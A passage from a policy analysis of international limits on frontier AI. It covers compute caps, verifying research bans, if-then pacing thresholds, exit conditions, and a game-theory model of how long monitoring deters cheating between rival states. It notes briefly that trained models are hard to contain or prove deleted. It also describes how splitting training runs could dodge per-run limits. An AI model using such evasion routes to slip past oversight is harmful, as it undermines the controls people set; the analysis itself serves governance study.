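| Limits on each training run | A breach is clear, but several small runs could add up to a large one | Slows it, unless nobody lowers the limits | Prevents most of them |
| Monitored data centres | Make large secret steps difficult | Show how fast chip stocks are growing | Settle how many declared chips a country has |
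| Research ban | Catches large steps better than small ones | Stops much of it, if laboratories obey | Creates new ones |
| Research Controls division | Can compare a new project with earlier ones | Can tighten the rules as methods improve | Settles honest ones, subject to a veto |
| Emergency changes | Stop a new loophole for 30 days | Respond quickly to a sudden advance | No direct effect |

The first weakness in the table is easy to fix. The draft's limits apply to each run separately, so a developer could train a model in a hundred runs of just under 10²² FLOP each and reach nearly 10²⁴ in total without an inspection. The European law already counts all the compute used to train a model, and the draft could do the same.

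Under this proposal, any AI development that exceeds the limits without permission would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer claimed to be doing. A government couldn't defend a large training run as a commercial project or an accident. This would deter probing, but it would also treat an honest mistake as the most serious violation.

### Checking what researchers do

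A new idea is easier to hide than a training run at a large data centre. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations had been developed with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The MIRI draft would let anyone own twice that much computing power without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such group of chips in the world.

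He lists 28 ways to check compliance anyway. Governments could protect and reward whistleblowers, interview researchers, place auditors in laboratories, or have AI systems search a company's code for forbidden experiments. They could also test new models for unexplained gains in capability, which would be especially useful against creep. If a model performed much better than expected for its training compute, that would reveal a new method even if no inspector had seen the research.

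The number of people to watch is small by the standards of most industries. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of those who could contribute to the most advanced research. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them, which makes the researchers easier to detect.

Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties and a loss of investment would reduce work on advanced AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If efficiency gains fell in proportion on a logarithmic scale, a threefold annual gain would shrink to about 1.12-fold at the 10% level. After three years, a given amount of computation would do what took 1.4 times as much at the start, rather than 27 times as much. The slowdown would be smaller if most progress came from a few talented people and those people carried on.

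It could also be much smaller once AI systems do the research. Governments can't track copied programs through interviews or job changes, as they could human researchers, but Scher points out that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Barnett considers preventing the training of such a system much easier than containing it afterwards. A model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train may run on a few, and its owner could never prove to a rival that every copy had been deleted.

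Scher doesn't say which research governments should ban. His methods could show that a laboratory had tested a new training technique on 12 March, but not whether the technique was a "dramatic" improvement. Inspectors can expose a government secretly taking small steps, but the two sides would still need to agree on what the evidence meant. Some methods may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a surprise inspection of another, but none has done so in almost 30 years.

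### If-then thresholds and ways out

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes a much lighter approach. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI development internationally. IFP calls "pacing" vague and suggests turning it into an if-then rule. Officials would identify the kinds of automated research likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to serving customers, building new applications or making AI safer.

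Pacing shares the main attraction of a capability ceiling, which is that people who expect very different things from AI could agree on it. Someone who doubts that research will ever become fully automated gives up little by accepting a limit at that point. But IFP sets no numbers and leaves open whether the limits should apply to the speed of research or to particular capabilities. It also says that AI could still improve much faster under pacing than it does today. Until officials fill in these details, two governments could both support pacing but have quite different limits in mind.

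The plan at least gives idle chips another purpose, which matters because OpenAI's restrictions on Astra mostly moved computing power to training other models. But a company could return its chips to research within days. IFP wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to develop shared guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. It also wants tighter chip export controls to preserve the American lead. China might reasonably object to limits that its rival was using to stay ahead.

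Any limit also needs a way to end. Finke assumes that governments would relax a compute limit in gradual steps, and asks what condition should allow each increase. A good condition would track whether AI had become safer, and both sides could tell when it had been met. These aims conflict. A fixed date is clear, but it doesn't measure safety. A condition such as "experts agree that the risk is low" is more relevant but easy to dispute. Companies with money at stake would also try to meet the condition whether or not AI was safe.

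Finke recommends a fixed period. At its start, governments would set up a new organisation to work out the conditions for lifting the limits. This postpones the argument until people know more, and gives the organisation a great deal of influence over it. The gradual increases could also resemble the drift Volokh describes in court decisions. If a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP had caused no harm, doubling it would seem a modest step, but ten doublings would multiply it by 1,024.

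### How long monitoring could hold an agreement together

Gan models how long two rivals would keep finding an agreement worthwhile. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly advances and its rival doesn't respond in time. If the rival does respond in time, both go back to racing and the cheater gets only 1.

Cheating doesn't pay if p, the probability of being caught in time, satisfies

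1 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) ≤ 2.5

This requires p to be at least 0.32, so monitoring can deter a rational government even if it would miss most violations. At p = 0.32, a government that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success.

The longer a leading country pauses, the faster its rival could catch up, so monitoring has to find violations sooner and costs more. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. With Gan's numbers, monitoring costs more than that once the rival could catch up in less than 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

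| Assumption | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart its own programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower is six months behind but has equal computing power | Never |

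These dates all depend on values that Gan chose as illustrations, and changing some of those values moves the dates a lot. When Gan replaced the assumed risks of catastrophe with those from the underlying scenario, cooperation was possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. So the model doesn't predict that a real agreement would last a year and a half. It also treats cheating as a single secret decision to resume work, so it doesn't show what would happen if a country cheated in small steps.

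The MIRI draft would let countries keep making chips as long as inspectors tracked them, so the growth in computing power that sets this time limit would continue. Scher and his colleagues accept this because chips are useful for running existing models. If Gan is right, they would also have to limit the total number of chips or make monitoring much cheaper. The last row suggests a further difficulty, because China would probably want an agreement that let it catch up in computing power, and the closer the two countries were, the less time either would have to respond to cheating.

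### Overbreadth, cost and power

A research ban broad enough to stop small steps will also stop much harmless work. *Article VIII*, on the companion website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book that calls for a ban on superintelligence, would restrict any new method that made advanced models more efficient to develop or use. That could include a way to run a hospital's AI system on half the electricity. The article would also restrict all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, however far that research was from producing anything dangerous.

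The MIRI draft is narrower, restricting only research that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It explicitly allows work on medicine, climate and other specific uses. But narrowing the ban makes it easier to dispute. A technique for training a medical model with less data might work just as well for a general one, and a laboratory could describe it as work on either. Scher and his colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, since it could cover a spellchecker.

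They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defend this one as the only way to keep a compute limit from leaking. The arithmetic supports them if governments want the limit to last for years. Barnett likewise thinks some research restrictions would probably be necessary for any pause longer than a few months. A government that wanted only a short pause, perhaps to finish a safety test, could avoid most of the drawbacks by leaving research alone and accepting a small leak.

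The harm would extend beyond AI companies. More efficient chips save electricity in every kind of data centre, and IFP warns that slowing advanced AI could delay new medicines and economic growth. Nobody can measure these losses in advance. The losses would be worth accepting if Scher and his colleagues are right that superintelligence could kill everyone, but very hard to justify if that claim is wrong. A numerical limit makes it easy to see whether a country has complied, but the right level for that limit would still be uncertain.

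Whoever revises the numbers would also have considerable power. A small change to the approved list of methods could close one company's main project and spare its competitor's. Governments would track where AI researchers worked and question them about it, and Scher thinks the penalties could include prison. The Executive Council could amend the whole agreement without the consent of any other member. A French or Indian laboratory would have to obey limits that the United States and China had set, and its government could escape them only by giving a year's notice and surrendering or disabling its larger groups of chips.

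Scher and his colleagues reply that having no agreement would be worse, because a handful of people at one company could end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest limiting each official's authority and publishing decisions. Their reply would persuade only people who think superintelligence is possible and fairly near. The two vetoes would prevent either government from using the revision process against the other, but wouldn't protect anyone else from the two acting together.
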